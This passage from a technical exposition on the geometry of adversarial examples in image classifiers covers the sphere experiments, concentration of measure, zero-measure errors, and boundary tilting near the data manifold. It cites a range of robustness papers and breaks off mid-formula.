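With photographs, nobody knows the full error set or the exact distribution of the data. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) avoids both problems by using an invented classification task. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions on one of two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, and the classifier has to say which sphere the point is on. The test points are drawn uniformly at random from the spheres and take the place of the noise used above.

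Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each on 50 million points. They tested it on 10 million random points from each sphere and found no errors. They then attacked it with a version of projected gradient descent that returned to the sphere after every step, so every altered input was a valid data point with the same label. The attack found errors at a mean distance of 0.18 from random starting points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

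The dimension made a large difference. When Gilmer and colleagues repeated the training in 100 dimensions, the mean distance levelled off at about 0.7. In the lower dimensions they tried, from 10 to 90, the attack eventually stopped finding errors, though some may still have existed.

A relative of the isoperimetric inequality applies to the sphere. Suppose a classifier gets a share q of the inner sphere wrong. The average distance from a random point to the nearest error is then greatest when the errors form a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut, and in n dimensions it is approximately

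Φ⁻¹(1 − q)/√n

For any classifier that gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong in 500 dimensions, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about 0.10. To check how close real networks come to this limit, Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters, on training sets of various sizes. Whenever a network's error rate was high enough to measure with a million samples, its average distance to an error was close to the limit. The errors of partly trained networks were therefore almost as far away, on average, as they would be if they formed a cap.

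For a cap to lie at an average distance of 0.18, Φ⁻¹(1 − q) must be 0.18 × √500 ≈ 4.02, so q must be about 3 × 10⁻⁵. A cap of that size would have produced nearly 300 errors among the 10 million test points on the inner sphere. One network, however, made no errors on those points, so one can be 95% confident that its q is below 3 × 10⁻⁷, about a hundredth of the cap's.

The network's errors are therefore closer to typical points than a cap of the same total size would be, so they must be scattered more widely over the sphere. If the attack missed the nearest error for some points, the true mean distance is even smaller than the measured one. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that vulnerability on this dataset follows from the amount of test error, which is a fair summary for the networks with measurable errors. For this network, however, the theorem allows an average distance of at least 0.22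 at the highest error rate compatible with the test, and more if the true rate is lower. The measured average of 0.18 is not far below 0.22, but the test error alone does not require the distance to be that small.

### A network that is wrong on most axes

The second network in the study shows how an error rate can be almost unimaginably small while errors remain within reach. It computes a weighted sum of squares. After a suitable rotation of the axes, it places an input z on the outer sphere if

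α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² > 1

and on the inner sphere otherwise. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, a sphere stretched or squashed along each axis, so one can read off exactly when it makes mistakes. A point of the inner sphere that lies on the first axis has z₁² = 1 and all its other coordinates zero, so the sum is simply α₁. The network gets this point wrong if α₁ is greater than 1. By the same argument, it makes errors on the outer sphere if any α is below 1/1.3², or about 0.59. It is perfect only if all 500 values lie between 0.59 and 1.

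The network reached a perfect solution when trained on 50 million points. It again made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere when trained on one million, but 325 of its 500 α values were outside the permitted range. Gilmer and colleagues estimated its error rate at about 10⁻²⁰. A figure caption in the same paper gives 394 wrong values and an error rate of 10⁻¹¹ for what appears to be the same experiment. Both error rates come from a bell-curve approximation, which is unreliable for such rare events, and no random test could check either rate.

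Random points are safe because their squared length is spread almost evenly over all 500 axes. The sum is then close to the average of the α values, where values that are too high cancel values that are too low. An attacker shifts the point towards axes whose α values are wrong in the same direction, so the errors no longer cancel.

Suppose half of the α values are 1.1 and the other half are 0.5, so that all 500 are wrong. The sum for a random point on the inner sphere is near 0.8, well below 1, and by a standard probability bound the chance of an error is below 10⁻³¹. For the sum to reach 1, five sixths of the point's squared length must lie on the axes with α = 1.1. A typical point has half of it there and can reach five sixths by moving 0.36 along the sphere, about a quarter of the distance between two random points.

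Ordinary training did not remove such errors and could even create them. Gilmer and colleagues started one network of this kind from a perfect solution and continued to train it. The average loss kept falling, but the worst loss rose rapidly, and after 1,000 steps an attack could find errors. Training minimizes the average loss, which hardly rises when wrong values cancel out.

### How much this explains for real images

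The sphere results depend on a property called concentration of measure. A distribution is concentrated if every set with a noticeable share of the probability lies close to almost every point drawn from the distribution. Uniform points on a high-dimensional sphere and Gaussian noise both have this property. If natural photographs have it too, any classifier that misclassifies a few per cent of ordinary test images must be vulnerable to small attacks, however it was trained.

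Gilmer and colleagues had doubts about this themselves. For handwritten digits, they found a half-space that contains 1% of the images but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from an image. A convolutional network they trained had a similar test error of 0.7%, but the average distance from an image to the network's nearest error was only 1.3. The distribution of digits would therefore permit a much more robust network with the same number of mistakes.

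*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a general method. The method searches for a region that contains a fixed share of the images and gains as few others as possible when it grows by the attacker's limit ε. If a classifier is wrong exactly on the original region, every image in the enlarged region is within ε of an error. So if the region gains few images, concentration does not force classifiers with that error rate to be vulnerable on many more images. The method covers the densest clusters of images with boxes and treats everything outside the boxes as the error region.

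On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255 per coordinate, one region grew from 5.94% of test images to 18.13%. A network trained on attacked images misclassified 12.70% of clean images and 52.96% of attacked ones. A region that began at a similar size, 14.22%, grew to only 29.21%, so concentration could account for at most about half of the network's errors under attack. For handwritten digits the figures were much closer, at 8.28% for the best region and 10.70% for a trained network.

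Those figures were only upper limits, since a better search might find a region that grows less. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, found such regions by searching among half-spaces that face the directions in which images vary most. They first tested the method on artificial Gaussian data, where it gave 84.18% against a known correct answer of 84.13%. Their results for CIFAR-10 were far lower than the earlier figures.

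| Limit per coordinate, CIFAR-10 | Enlarged region, Mahloujifar and colleagues | Enlarged region, Prescott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 8.13% | 5.28% |
| 4/255 | 13.66% | 5.68% |
| 8/255 | 18.13% | 6.28% |
| 16/255 | 28.83% | 7.34% |

All the regions contained between 5% and 6.1% of the test images before they grew. At 8/255 the half-space grew from 5.22% to 6.28%, so concentration forces about one additional image in a hundred to be vulnerable. The near-match for handwritten digits also disappeared. For regions that start at slightly over 1%, the best result at a limit of 0.3 fell from 7.24% to 1.75%. These results support Prescott and colleagues' conclusion that concentration is not an important cause of vulnerability on these image collections.

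Neither method shows that a training procedure could produce a classifier with such convenient errors. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, argue that it usually could not. In their example, two classes each form a Gaussian cloud of points, and the region that grows least is a half-space at the far edge of one cloud. Every point there has the same label, so even a crude classifier would be right. Real classifiers make their mistakes between the clouds. Zhang and Evans therefore considered only regions whose images have uncertain labels, measured by how much people disagreed when labelling the CIFAR-10 test images, and the highest robustness that seemed possible was then much lower. They suggest that ambiguous images explain more of the vulnerability of the best robust networks than concentration does.

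Recent work on larger images also separates vulnerability from concentration. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) used photographs of seeds and food, along with AI-generated pictures, each at several resolutions. They estimated the volume of a box around each class and found that it shrank at least exponentially as the dimension grew. A well-known theorem makes attacks inevitable if each class is spread thinly over the space. For classes packed this tightly, the theorem's lower bound on the probability of a successful attack is negative, so it guarantees nothing.

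Attacks nevertheless became easier as the resolution rose, in the sense that they needed a smaller average change per coordinate. For one classifier of seed photographs, the mean squared change per coordinate that sufficed for 90% of images fell tenfold between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels. The total Euclidean length of the attack roughly doubled, however, because the larger images have 39 times as many coordinates. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from the data or from the design of the networks.

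Some limits on robustness hold for every classifier if one counts all possible images, most of which look like static. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, prove that in all classes but one, an attacker can change the label of nearly every image by altering a number of pixels proportional to the image's width, a fraction of the total that shrinks toward zero as images get larger. The theorem applies to people classifying images as well as to networks, but it has little bearing on natural photographs, which make up a negligible part of all possible images.

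The inequality that Ford and colleagues use still applies, because they use it for Gaussian noise around a single image, and that noise is concentrated however natural photographs are distributed. Their explanation starts from a network's errors on noisy images, unlike the explanation that failed on real data, which starts from its errors on clean ones.

### Why noise tests still miss the attacks

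Ford and colleagues infer that small attacks exist from the error rate under much longer noise. In their example, the noise has length 5.54 and the attack has length 0.23. If a tester shortened the noise to 0.23, the noise would cross the same flat boundary less than once in 10⁶⁰⁰ draws.

The same reasoning applies to the ResNet-18 in the *PRBench* results, which kept the right label on 97.64% of noisy copies but on no attacked images. An attacker limited to 8/255 per coordinate can push all 3,072 coordinates in the most harmful direction at once, which moves the image about 1.39 towards a flat boundary that faces in a typical direction. Uniform noise with the same limit has a standard deviation of 0.018 in any one direction. A boundary beyond the attacker's reach would therefore be 77 standard deviations away, and noise would cross it less than once in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ draws. The observed error rate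 of 2.4% is far higher than that. Even when an image has no errors in its 100 noisy copies, that isn't evidence that its nearest boundary is beyond the attacker's reach.

On the half-space model, then, a noise robustness of 97.64% predicts failure under attack. Safety depends on how many standard deviations of noise separate the image from the boundary, not on the percentage itself. Training on noise does not easily move the boundary far enough away. In a CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained and tested with σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images still had a noise error rate of at least one in a thousand. If the boundary is flat, that rate means there is an error within a distance of 0.31 from the image.

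Errors under noise are therefore a sign that attacks may succeed, and Ford and colleagues also use them to expose defences that only appear to work. Finding no errors under noise is much weaker evidence. It could mean that the boundary is far away, the noise was too small, or the errors are as sparse as in the sphere experiment. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, likewise treats the amount of vulnerable data and an attack's ability to reach an error as separate questions.

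## Errors that occupy zero volume, or almost none

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples" and made the first guess about where such errors lie. They found an adversarial example close to every image they tried, yet the same networks rarely failed on ordinary test images. They suggested that the misclassified inputs might be extremely improbable but "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so that a test set almost never contains one although every test image has one nearby.

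Szegedy and colleagues' measurements on handwritten digits fitted this idea. A small network with two hidden layers of 100 units labelled every training image correctly, but it failed on all of them after an attack that changed pixels by an average (root mean square) of 0.058. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1, it failed on 0% of the images. With σ = 0.3, about five times the size of the attack, it failed on 5%. They said they did not know how often adversarial inputs occur. Taken literally, though, their analogy implies the widest possible gap between noise and attack, because noise would cause errors at a rate of exactly zero while every input would have an error arbitrarily close to it.

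### The rational-number classifier

A set of numbers is dense if every interval, however short, contains a member of the set. The rational numbers, which are the fractions of whole numbers, are dense, but their total length is zero. To show this, we can list them in order of the size of their numerators and denominators. If we cover the first with an interval of length 0.001/2, the second with one of length 0.001/4, the third with one of length 0.001/8, and so on, the intervals together are at most 0.001 long. The same argument works with any smaller positive number in place of 0.001. A number drawn at random from an interval is therefore irrational with probability 1.

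Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the analogy into a classifier that separates positive numbers from negative ones. It answers correctly for every irrational number and wrongly for every rational one. Its accuracy on randomly drawn numbers is 100%, and random noise spread over an interval never causes an error. Yet an attacker can cause an error on any input, however small the limit ε on the change. For example, the classifier correctly labels π as positive but labels 3.1416 as negative, although the two differ by less than 0.00001.

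Simpler error sets can also have zero volume, and the share of inputs they leave vulnerable can range from almost none to all. Suppose an image classifier is right everywhere except at one exact image. Only inputs within ε of that image are vulnerable, and in 3,072 dimensions they make up hardly any of the space. If the classifier is instead wrong whenever the first coordinate is exactly 0.5, the errors form a flat 3,071-dimensional sheet. An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to 8/255 can reach this sheet from any image whose first coordinate lies between 0.469 and 0.531. With parallel sheets spaced 0.01 apart, every image has an error within 0.005, although the total volume of the errors is still zero.

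Tanay and Griffin doubted that training would ever produce a rule as strange as the rational-number classifier. Szegedy and colleagues had pointed to the non-linearity of deep networks but had not explained how it would create such pockets of error. Tanay and Griffin preferred an explanation in which an ordinary boundary tilts until it runs close to the data.

### Why continuous scores rule out isolated errors

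An ordinary network cannot represent the rational-number classifier. The network computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest. As Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) explain in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and applies a continuous function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Because all these steps are continuous, a small enough change to the input changes the scores by as little as one likes, and only the final step from scores to a label can change abruptly.

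Let z be an input that the network gets strictly wrong, meaning that a wrong class outscores the right one by a gap g > 0 instead of tying with it. Because the scores are continuous, there is a ball of some radius t > 0 around z in which every score stays within g/3 of its value at z. In this ball, the wrong class's score falls by at most g/3 and the right class's score rises by at most g/3, so the right class still scores lower. If t is also small enough that the true label does not change, every point in the ball is an error.

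A set is open if every point in it has a ball around it that lies entirely within the set. The rational numbers are not open, because every ball around a rational number also contains irrational ones. If a network's scores are continuous, its strict errors form an open set. A ball has positive volume in any number of dimensions, so such a network either makes no strict errors or makes a set of them with positive volume.

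Gaussian noise can reach every part of the space, so a single strict error anywhere makes μ greater than zero. How much greater depends on the size of the ball of misclassified points around the error, and hence on how steeply the scores can change. Szegedy and colleagues described networks as "fairly discontinuous", but the scores are continuous, though they can be very steep. Szegedy's team also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, can magnify a change. The limits for its eight layers lie between 2.75 and 11, and their product is about 790,000, leaving out the normalization steps. With that limit, a wrong class that leads by 1 keeps its lead for a distance of at least 1/(2 × 790,000), or about 6 × 10⁻⁷, though the real distance may be much longer.

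Ties are an exception. Suppose the right class scores (z₁ − 0.5)², where z₁ is the first coordinate of the input, and the wrong class always scores 0. The right class wins except where z₁ is exactly 0.5. If the program settles ties in favour of the wrong class, the errors form a flat sheet with zero volume. If the wrong class scores 0.0001 instead, the sheet thickens into a slab 0.02 wide, and if it scores −0.0001, the errors disappear. Training is very unlikely to produce the exact value needed for a zero-volume sheet. At an ordinary boundary, where one score overtakes another, the ties are only the edge of regions that do have volume.

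Programs that are not continuous can also make errors of zero volume. A program that looks up each image in a stored list and returns the listed label can be wrong at a single point. Hard thresholds and rounding allow such errors only at the exact values where the output jumps. For example, a rule that calls a pixel bright above 0.5 and dark below it has a region with volume on each side, so it can make an error of zero volume only if it treats exactly 0.5 differently from the values around it.

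All computers round their results, so a network in use only approximates a continuous function. Graphics processors may also add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which changes the rounding. *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (2025) identifies this as a source of vulnerability for inputs close to the decision boundary. An input with a clear gap between its scores is not affected.

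### Stored images and text are finite in number

So far each coordinate could take any value between 0 and 1. An image file usually stores 8 bits per coordinate, which allows only 256 values, so there are 256³⁰⁷² ≈ 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible CIFAR-10 images. A finite set of points has zero volume, so volume is no longer a useful measure, because the images that a network labels correctly have zero volume too. The rational-number classifier is an extreme case, because every number in a computer's ordinary formats is rational and a program that used its rule would be wrong every time.

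For stored inputs, the sensible measure of errors is the share of inputs that are misclassified, or the probability of drawing one from a given distribution. If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 8/255, each has as many as 17 possible values, and an image can have about 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted variants. Suppose that 10²⁴ of them are errors. A random draw finds one with probability 10⁻³⁷⁵⁶, which is greater than zero but too small to matter in testing. The same reasoning applies to text, because a limited vocabulary and length allow only finitely many texts. Errors of "zero measure" in stored images or text can therefore only mean errors of negligible probability.

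The continuity argument is also weaker for stored images. Two different stored images differ by at least 1/255, or about 0.004, in some coordinate, which is thousands of times the radius of 6 × 10⁻⁷ in the AlexNet calculation. A ball of radius 6 × 10⁻⁷ around a misclassified stored image therefore contains no other storable image. An image file can be misclassified while all the files closest to it are classified correctly, even though the network's error region has volume.

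Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue that there is no good reason for a classifier's output to change in response to differences smaller than the precision of the data format. In their best-known demonstration, they changed every coordinate of a photograph by about one step of an 8-bit image, and GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network, classified it differently. A storable image that differs from the original photograph in every coordinate could not be much closer to it than this misclassified one.

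### A wide region can hold almost none of the volume

Random noise can miss an error region even when the region is not thin. Suppose the noise is uniform over a ball of radius δ around x, and the errors fill a smaller ball of radius 0.49δ centred 0.5δ from x. The smaller ball is almost half as wide as the noise ball, and its nearest point is only 0.01δ from x.

Since volume grows with the nth power of the radius,

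μ = (0.49δ/δ)ⁿ = 0.49ⁿ

In two dimensions, a misclassified ball 0.49 times as wide as the noise ball fills 24% of its volume, and a few random samples would find the errors. In 3,072 dimensions, the share is about 10⁻⁹⁵². Any misclassified ball less than half as wide as the noise ball has a share below 2⁻³⁰⁷² in that many dimensions, which is less than 10⁻⁹²⁴.

The noise misses the smaller ball because it nearly always lands near the surface of the larger one and almost never samples the interior, including the points close to x.

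*A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) defines an image's "adversarial volume" as the volume between the network's boundary and that of a perfect classifier. It infers that this volume must be very small, since otherwise a few samples of random noise would include an error. This is correct if "small" means a small share of the volume the noise covers. But a region with a share of 10⁻⁹⁵² can be nearly half as wide as the whole neighbourhood, so a small share does not imply that the region is narrow.

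### The supremum and the essential supremum

The supremum of a loss over a neighbourhood, here simply its maximum, includes every error, while the essential supremum excludes errors of zero measure. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the rational-number classifier has a supremum of 1 and an essential supremum of 0 around any input farther than ε from zero. For a network with continuous scores, the two are equal when the measure is volume, apart from ties, because wherever a wrong class scores strictly higher than the correct one, it also does so across a surrounding region of positive volume.

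Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2022), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, ask which classifier is best against an attacker if a learner may choose almost any rule, whether or not a network could represent it. They measure adversarial risk, the probability that an attacker with limit ε can make the classifier fail on an input drawn from the data, and prove that with two classes it splits into two parts:

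adversarial risk = ordinary error rate + P(the input is correctly labelled but lies within ε of the region with the other label)

Changing a classifier on a set that has zero probability under the data leaves the ordinary error rate unchanged but can greatly change the adversarial risk. The rational-number classifier has an ordinary error rate of 0 and an adversarial risk of 100%. If a learner instead gives each rational number the same label as the irrational numbers around it, the ordinary error rate is still 0, but the adversarial risk falls to the probability that an input lies within ε of zero, where the true label changes.

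An unrestricted learner can therefore remove errors of zero measure without lowering its average accuracy. Training only for average accuracy does not encourage this, because such errors do not affect the average. Bungert and colleagues also prove that, with ordinary straight-line distance, at least one of the classifiers with the lowest adversarial risk has a smooth boundary. A smooth boundary rules out isolated wrong points and dense sets of them.

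An essential supremum depends on the choice of measure. Bungert and colleagues give an example with two differently labeled data points, at −1 and +1, and an attacker who can move a point by up to 1.5. Both points can reach any number between −0.5 and 0.5, and whichever label a classifier gives that number is wrong for one of them. Every classifier's adversarial risk is therefore at least 50%. But if the essential supremum uses the data distribution as its measure, everything except the two data points has zero measure. The attacker then gains nothing by moving a point, and the risk of a classifier that labels both points correctly drops to 0. The same choice of measure arises for training methods that tolerate small error regions.

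Real learners choose among networks of a limited size, which can make errors unavoidable. In *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) construct classification problems for any distance ε, however small. They prove that, given enough training and test data, every network with a fixed number of layers and units makes errors within ε of some data points, and that an attacker can reach these errors by changing at most two coordinates. Another network, whose size depends on the data, correctly classifies every data point and a small neighbourhood of each. Bastounis and colleagues built these problems for the proof, so the theorem does not show that networks for photographs fail for the same reason.

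### A conjecture tested on ten networks

*Understanding Adversarial Examples Through Deep Neural Network's Classification Boundary and Uncertainty Regions* (Shu, Xi and Kamhoua, 2022) revived the idea of zero-measure errors with experiments on trained networks. Shu and colleagues trained LeNet ten times on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, changing only the random starting point. The ten networks misclassified between 1.2% and 3.5% of test images. The researchers then used several algorithms to attack one of the networks, starting from a single image of the digit 1. They needed at least 80 to 100 altered images from an algorithm, all with the same wrong label.

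For each group of altered images, they recorded the lowest and highest value of every pixel that the attack had changed. They kept the pixels with the widest ranges and left out those that were almost constant. These ranges define a box in which the chosen pixels vary freely and all the others stay fixed. They drew 1,000 random images from each box and tested all ten networks on them.

| Attack and wrong label | Pixels that vary, out of 784 | Errors, attacked network | Errors, other nine networks |
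|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, "2" | 375 | 91.5% | 0% for all nine |
| Basic iterative, "7" | 380 | 78.2% | 0% for all nine |
| Moment iterative, "0" | 230 | 99.6% | 0% to 100% |
| Pointwise, "8" | 35 | 80.9% | 48% to 97.4% |
| NewtonFool, "2" | 60 | 0% | 0% to 100% |
| Carlini–Wagner, "6" | 150 | 0% | 0% to 100% |

An earlier version of the study, *Understanding Adversarial Examples Through Deep Neural Network's Response Surface and Uncertainty Regions* (2021), lists 29 boxes for the digit. The attacked network misclassified more than half of the samples in each of 21 boxes and none in three others. Random sampling can therefore find errors easily once an attack has shown where to sample.

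Shu and colleagues conjectured from these results that all such regions together have zero probability and that the network's function is discontinuous at their edges. They also proved that two networks that differ only on a countable collection of lower-dimensional regions have the same expected error rate under any continuous distribution of data. If the conjectures were true, no amount of ordinary test data could distinguish a vulnerable network from a safe one.

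The theorem is sound, but the experiment does not show that it applies to LeNet. The boxes have zero volume because Shu and colleagues fixed some of the pixels. The box with 375 free pixels, for example, holds the other 409 at exact values, so it is a slice of the 784-dimensional space. Slices through an error region with positive volume would give the same results. LeNet's scores are continuous, so every strict error among the samples is surrounded by a 784-dimensional ball of errors. For LeNet as a mathematical function, this refutes the conjecture about discontinuity, and also the conjecture about zero probability if probability means volume or Gaussian noise. A region with positive volume could still have zero probability under the data if no real image ever falls in it.

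Other results in the study point to thick regions. When Shu and colleagues let more of the attacked pixels change, the fast gradient sign and Carlini–Wagner boxes moved to places where the attacked network misclassified nearly every sample. They repeated the experiment with a CIFAR-10 photograph of an aeroplane and MobileNet, a more modern network. The attacked network misclassified every sample once the box had about 200 free dimensions and still did at 2,000, so the region of errors was thick in at least those 2,000 directions.

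Shu and colleagues say all this happens in a small neighbourhood of the clean image, but the distances they report are hard to interpret. They list the sampled aeroplane images as 64 to 67 away from the original, but on the paper's pixel scale of 0 to 1, no two CIFAR-10 images can be more than 55.4 apart.

### Narrow pockets or broad regions

Goodfellow and colleagues rejected the comparison with rational numbers partly because separately trained networks often make the same mistakes. If errors occurred only at exact, scattered points, two networks would rarely share them. They argued that any disturbance should cause an error if it is large enough and points partly in the direction of rising loss. They moved an image of a 4 along one such direction and plotted the network's scores for all ten digits. The plot covers only one line through one image, but along it the scores changed almost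 linearly and the wrong answers persisted over a long stretch.

The results of Szegedy and colleagues support the same view on a larger scale. They lengthened each disturbance from an average of about 0.06 per pixel to 0.1. The attacked network still misclassified 100% of the images, although the longer disturbances would have moved them past any isolated errors. A network of another size, trained on the same data, misclassified 98% of the lengthened attacks, up from 26.2% of the originals. Networks evidently share errors more often when the input lies farther past the boundary. This may also help explain why the nine retrained copies of LeNet made no errors in two of the boxes.

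Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, probed the space around adversarial images by adding random noise to them. They used two classifiers of handwritten digits and OverFeat, an ImageNet network with 146,523 input values. For each classifier, they made 125 adversarial images and added noise whose variance ranged from 1/32 to 32 times that of the attack, with 100 random copies at each level. They needed noise considerably stronger than the attack to escape the wrong label completely, especially with OverFeat. Even faint noise would have restored the right label if the adversarial images were isolated points. The clean images were even more stable than the adversarial ones.

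A flat boundary would produce this pattern. In 146,523 dimensions, noise as long as the attack typically moves an image only 1/383 of that length towards the boundary. An adversarial image that has crossed the boundary by 1% of the attack's length is therefore almost four standard deviations of the noise away from it. The clean image is much farther from the boundary, on the other side, so it should withstand more noise.

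The same set of errors can thus fit both descriptions, narrow pockets and broad regions. Take a CIFAR-10 image at distance r from a flat boundary and add noise of radius 5r. At most 3 in 10²⁸ noisy copies are misclassified. For an adversarial image that lies r beyond the boundary, the same bound applies to the noisy copies that are classified correctly. Szegedy and colleagues called the errors pockets because random samples around a clean image hardly ever land in them, but this is also true of errors that fill a half-space.

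Later work has examined how far these regions extend and whether they are connected. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports several adversarial directions at right angles to one another that together span one continuous space of errors. *MoCo-EA* (2026) starts with two successful attacks on the same image and searches for a path between them that stays misclassified. Curved paths, adjusted by optimization, stayed misclassified at the sampled points. On ImageNet, straight paths succeeded only about 12% to 37% of the time. A convex region, such as a half-space, contains the straight line between any two of its points, so the error regions in this test must have been non-convex.

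Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) found in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks* that nearly straight paths generally connect inputs with similar predictions. They conjecture that this is a geometric effect of high dimension that occurs even in untrained networks. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) extends the search from paths to surfaces and tests whether a loop of images with the same label can be filled in without leaving that label's region. These results are evidence against whole classes being made up of scattered specks, but they don't show how much volume a class's region has, since even a flat sheet, which has zero volume, is connected and has no holes.

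In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) argue that the regions fill nearly all of image space. They started from random static and changed it step by step until a network assigned it to a chosen class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence. For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack, the resulting images were spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Among 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions tended to be more robust to attack.

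Salvatore and colleagues' measure, the participation ratio, compares the variance of the samples in different directions and is highest when the variance is spread evenly. It does not measure volume. Random points on the surface of a sphere in 3,072 dimensions would score close to 3,072, although the surface has zero volume. The static they started from would also score close to 3,072, so small changes to it would leave the score high. The result still suggests that a confident "cat" lies within reach of almost any static, but it is weaker evidence about the volume of errors around a photograph.

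Burfitt and colleagues come closer to measuring a volume. The decision boundary has zero volume, so they estimate the volume of a thin layer around it. They draw random points, for example from small boxes around the training images, and attack each point with perturbations no larger than a very small limit. The share of points whose label changes is an estimate of the fraction of the sampled region that lies within that limit of the boundary. For a thin enough layer, this share is proportional to the boundary's area. The sampling accuracy depends on the number of points, not on the dimension, but the estimate is too low whenever the attack misses a nearby boundary.

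Among convolutional networks for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, those with higher test accuracy had less decision boundary near the data. For networks without convolutions, the relationship varied by dataset. The method counts all parts of the boundary equally, including those where the true label changes, so a large amount of boundary near the data does not by itself mean a large volume of errors.

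## Errors that lie off the surface where real data sit

A network with continuous scores can make errors that have zero probability under the data, even though its errors, apart from ties, always have positive volume. Real photographs take up very little of the space of possible images. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, for example, so one can guess many of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph from the others. Researchers therefore often picture the photographs of a class as lying on a thin, curved surface of k dimensions, where k is much smaller than n. Most papers call this surface the data manifold. Salvatore and colleagues estimated k at about 20 for a class of CIFAR-10 photographs, using the distances between each photograph and its two nearest neighbours.

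If all real data lie exactly on a surface of zero volume, the region off the surface has probability zero under the data, even though it contains all the volume of the space. A test set drawn from the data never includes a point from that region, so a classifier can be wrong everywhere in it and still score 100%, however large the test set is.

Real photographs lie only approximately on a smooth surface, because sensor noise moves them slightly off it. This gives the surface some thickness, so the space next to it has a small positive probability. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, point out that lenses and image compression also leave traces, so it is very hard to tell whether an altered photograph is still on the surface.

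### Tilting a boundary without changing its test score

Suppose all real inputs lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, with one class to the left of zero and the other to the right, and the true label depends only on horizontal position. A vertical boundary through zero separates the classes, and an input at −1 is at distance 1 from it. If the boundary is rotated around zero until it makes an angle of only 1° with the axis, it still meets the axis only at zero, so the classifier still labels every real input correctly. But the input at −1 is now only sin 1° ≈ 0.017 from the boundary, and an attacker can cross it by moving the input almost straight up or down. The classifier is wrong in two wedges of 89° each, which cover nearly half of the plane but have zero probability under the data.

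Tanay and Griffin call this boundary tilting. If the data do not vary at all in some direction, a flat boundary can tilt along that direction by any angle short of 90° without changing a single label. If the data vary a little, tilting changes a few labels. For data that follow a bell curve with variance v₁ across the upright boundary and v₂ in the direction of the tilt, tilting from θ₁ to θ₂ changes the labels of a share

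(1/π) × [arctan(√(v₂/v₁) tan θ₂) − arctan(√(v₂/v₁) tan θ₁)]

of all inputs. In Tanay and Griffin's example v₂ is a millionth of v₁, and the boundary tilts from 9° to 81° away from upright. Only 0.2% of the labels change, but an input that was 1 unit from the upright boundary goes from a distance of 0.99 to one of 0.16. At 89° the distance would be 0.017, at a cost of 1.8% of the labels.

Tanay and Griffin suspected that overfitting causes the tilt. They trained linear support vector machines, which place a flat boundary as far as possible from the nearest training images, to separate handwritten 3s from 7s. They measured tilt as the angle between the direction in which the classifier's score rises fastest and the line from the average 3 to the average 7. As they reduced the penalty on complicated fits, which made the classifier fit the training images more closely, the tilt grew from about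 4° to 83°. Test error was lowest at an intermediate penalty. With weaker penalties, the extra tilt only helped the classifier memorise difficult training images.

Tanay and Griffin devised an artificial task in which the right half of each image was black for one class and white for the other, and the left half was random noise. They then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, which no rule can label reliably. The decision boundary tilted by 3° in a classifier that tolerated some training errors, but by 87° in one that had to fit every training image. A barely visible disturbance could fool the second classifier.

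The classifiers for 3s and 7s leaned towards directions in which the images varied slightly, but never towards directions with no variation, since those cannot help to fit a training image. Overfitting therefore explains errors in regions of low probability better than errors in regions of exactly zero probability. Tanay and Griffin's only evidence for this explanation in deep networks was that the perturbations that fool such networks also look like fine-grained noise.

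### How many directions lead off the surface

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, stress the surface's codimension, n − k, the number of independent directions that lead off it. A circle has codimension 1 in a plane and 499 in a space of 500 dimensions. To resist every attack of length up to ε, a classifier must be right at every point within ε of the surface. These points form a tube that has n dimensions, even though the surface has only k.

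Getting the neighbourhood of each training point right is not enough to fill the tube. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that if N training points lie on a surface of k-dimensional volume V, and ε is small enough that the tube does not run into itself, balls of radius ε around the points cover a share of the tube that is at most of order

(2π/(n − k))^(k/2) × Nεᵏ/V

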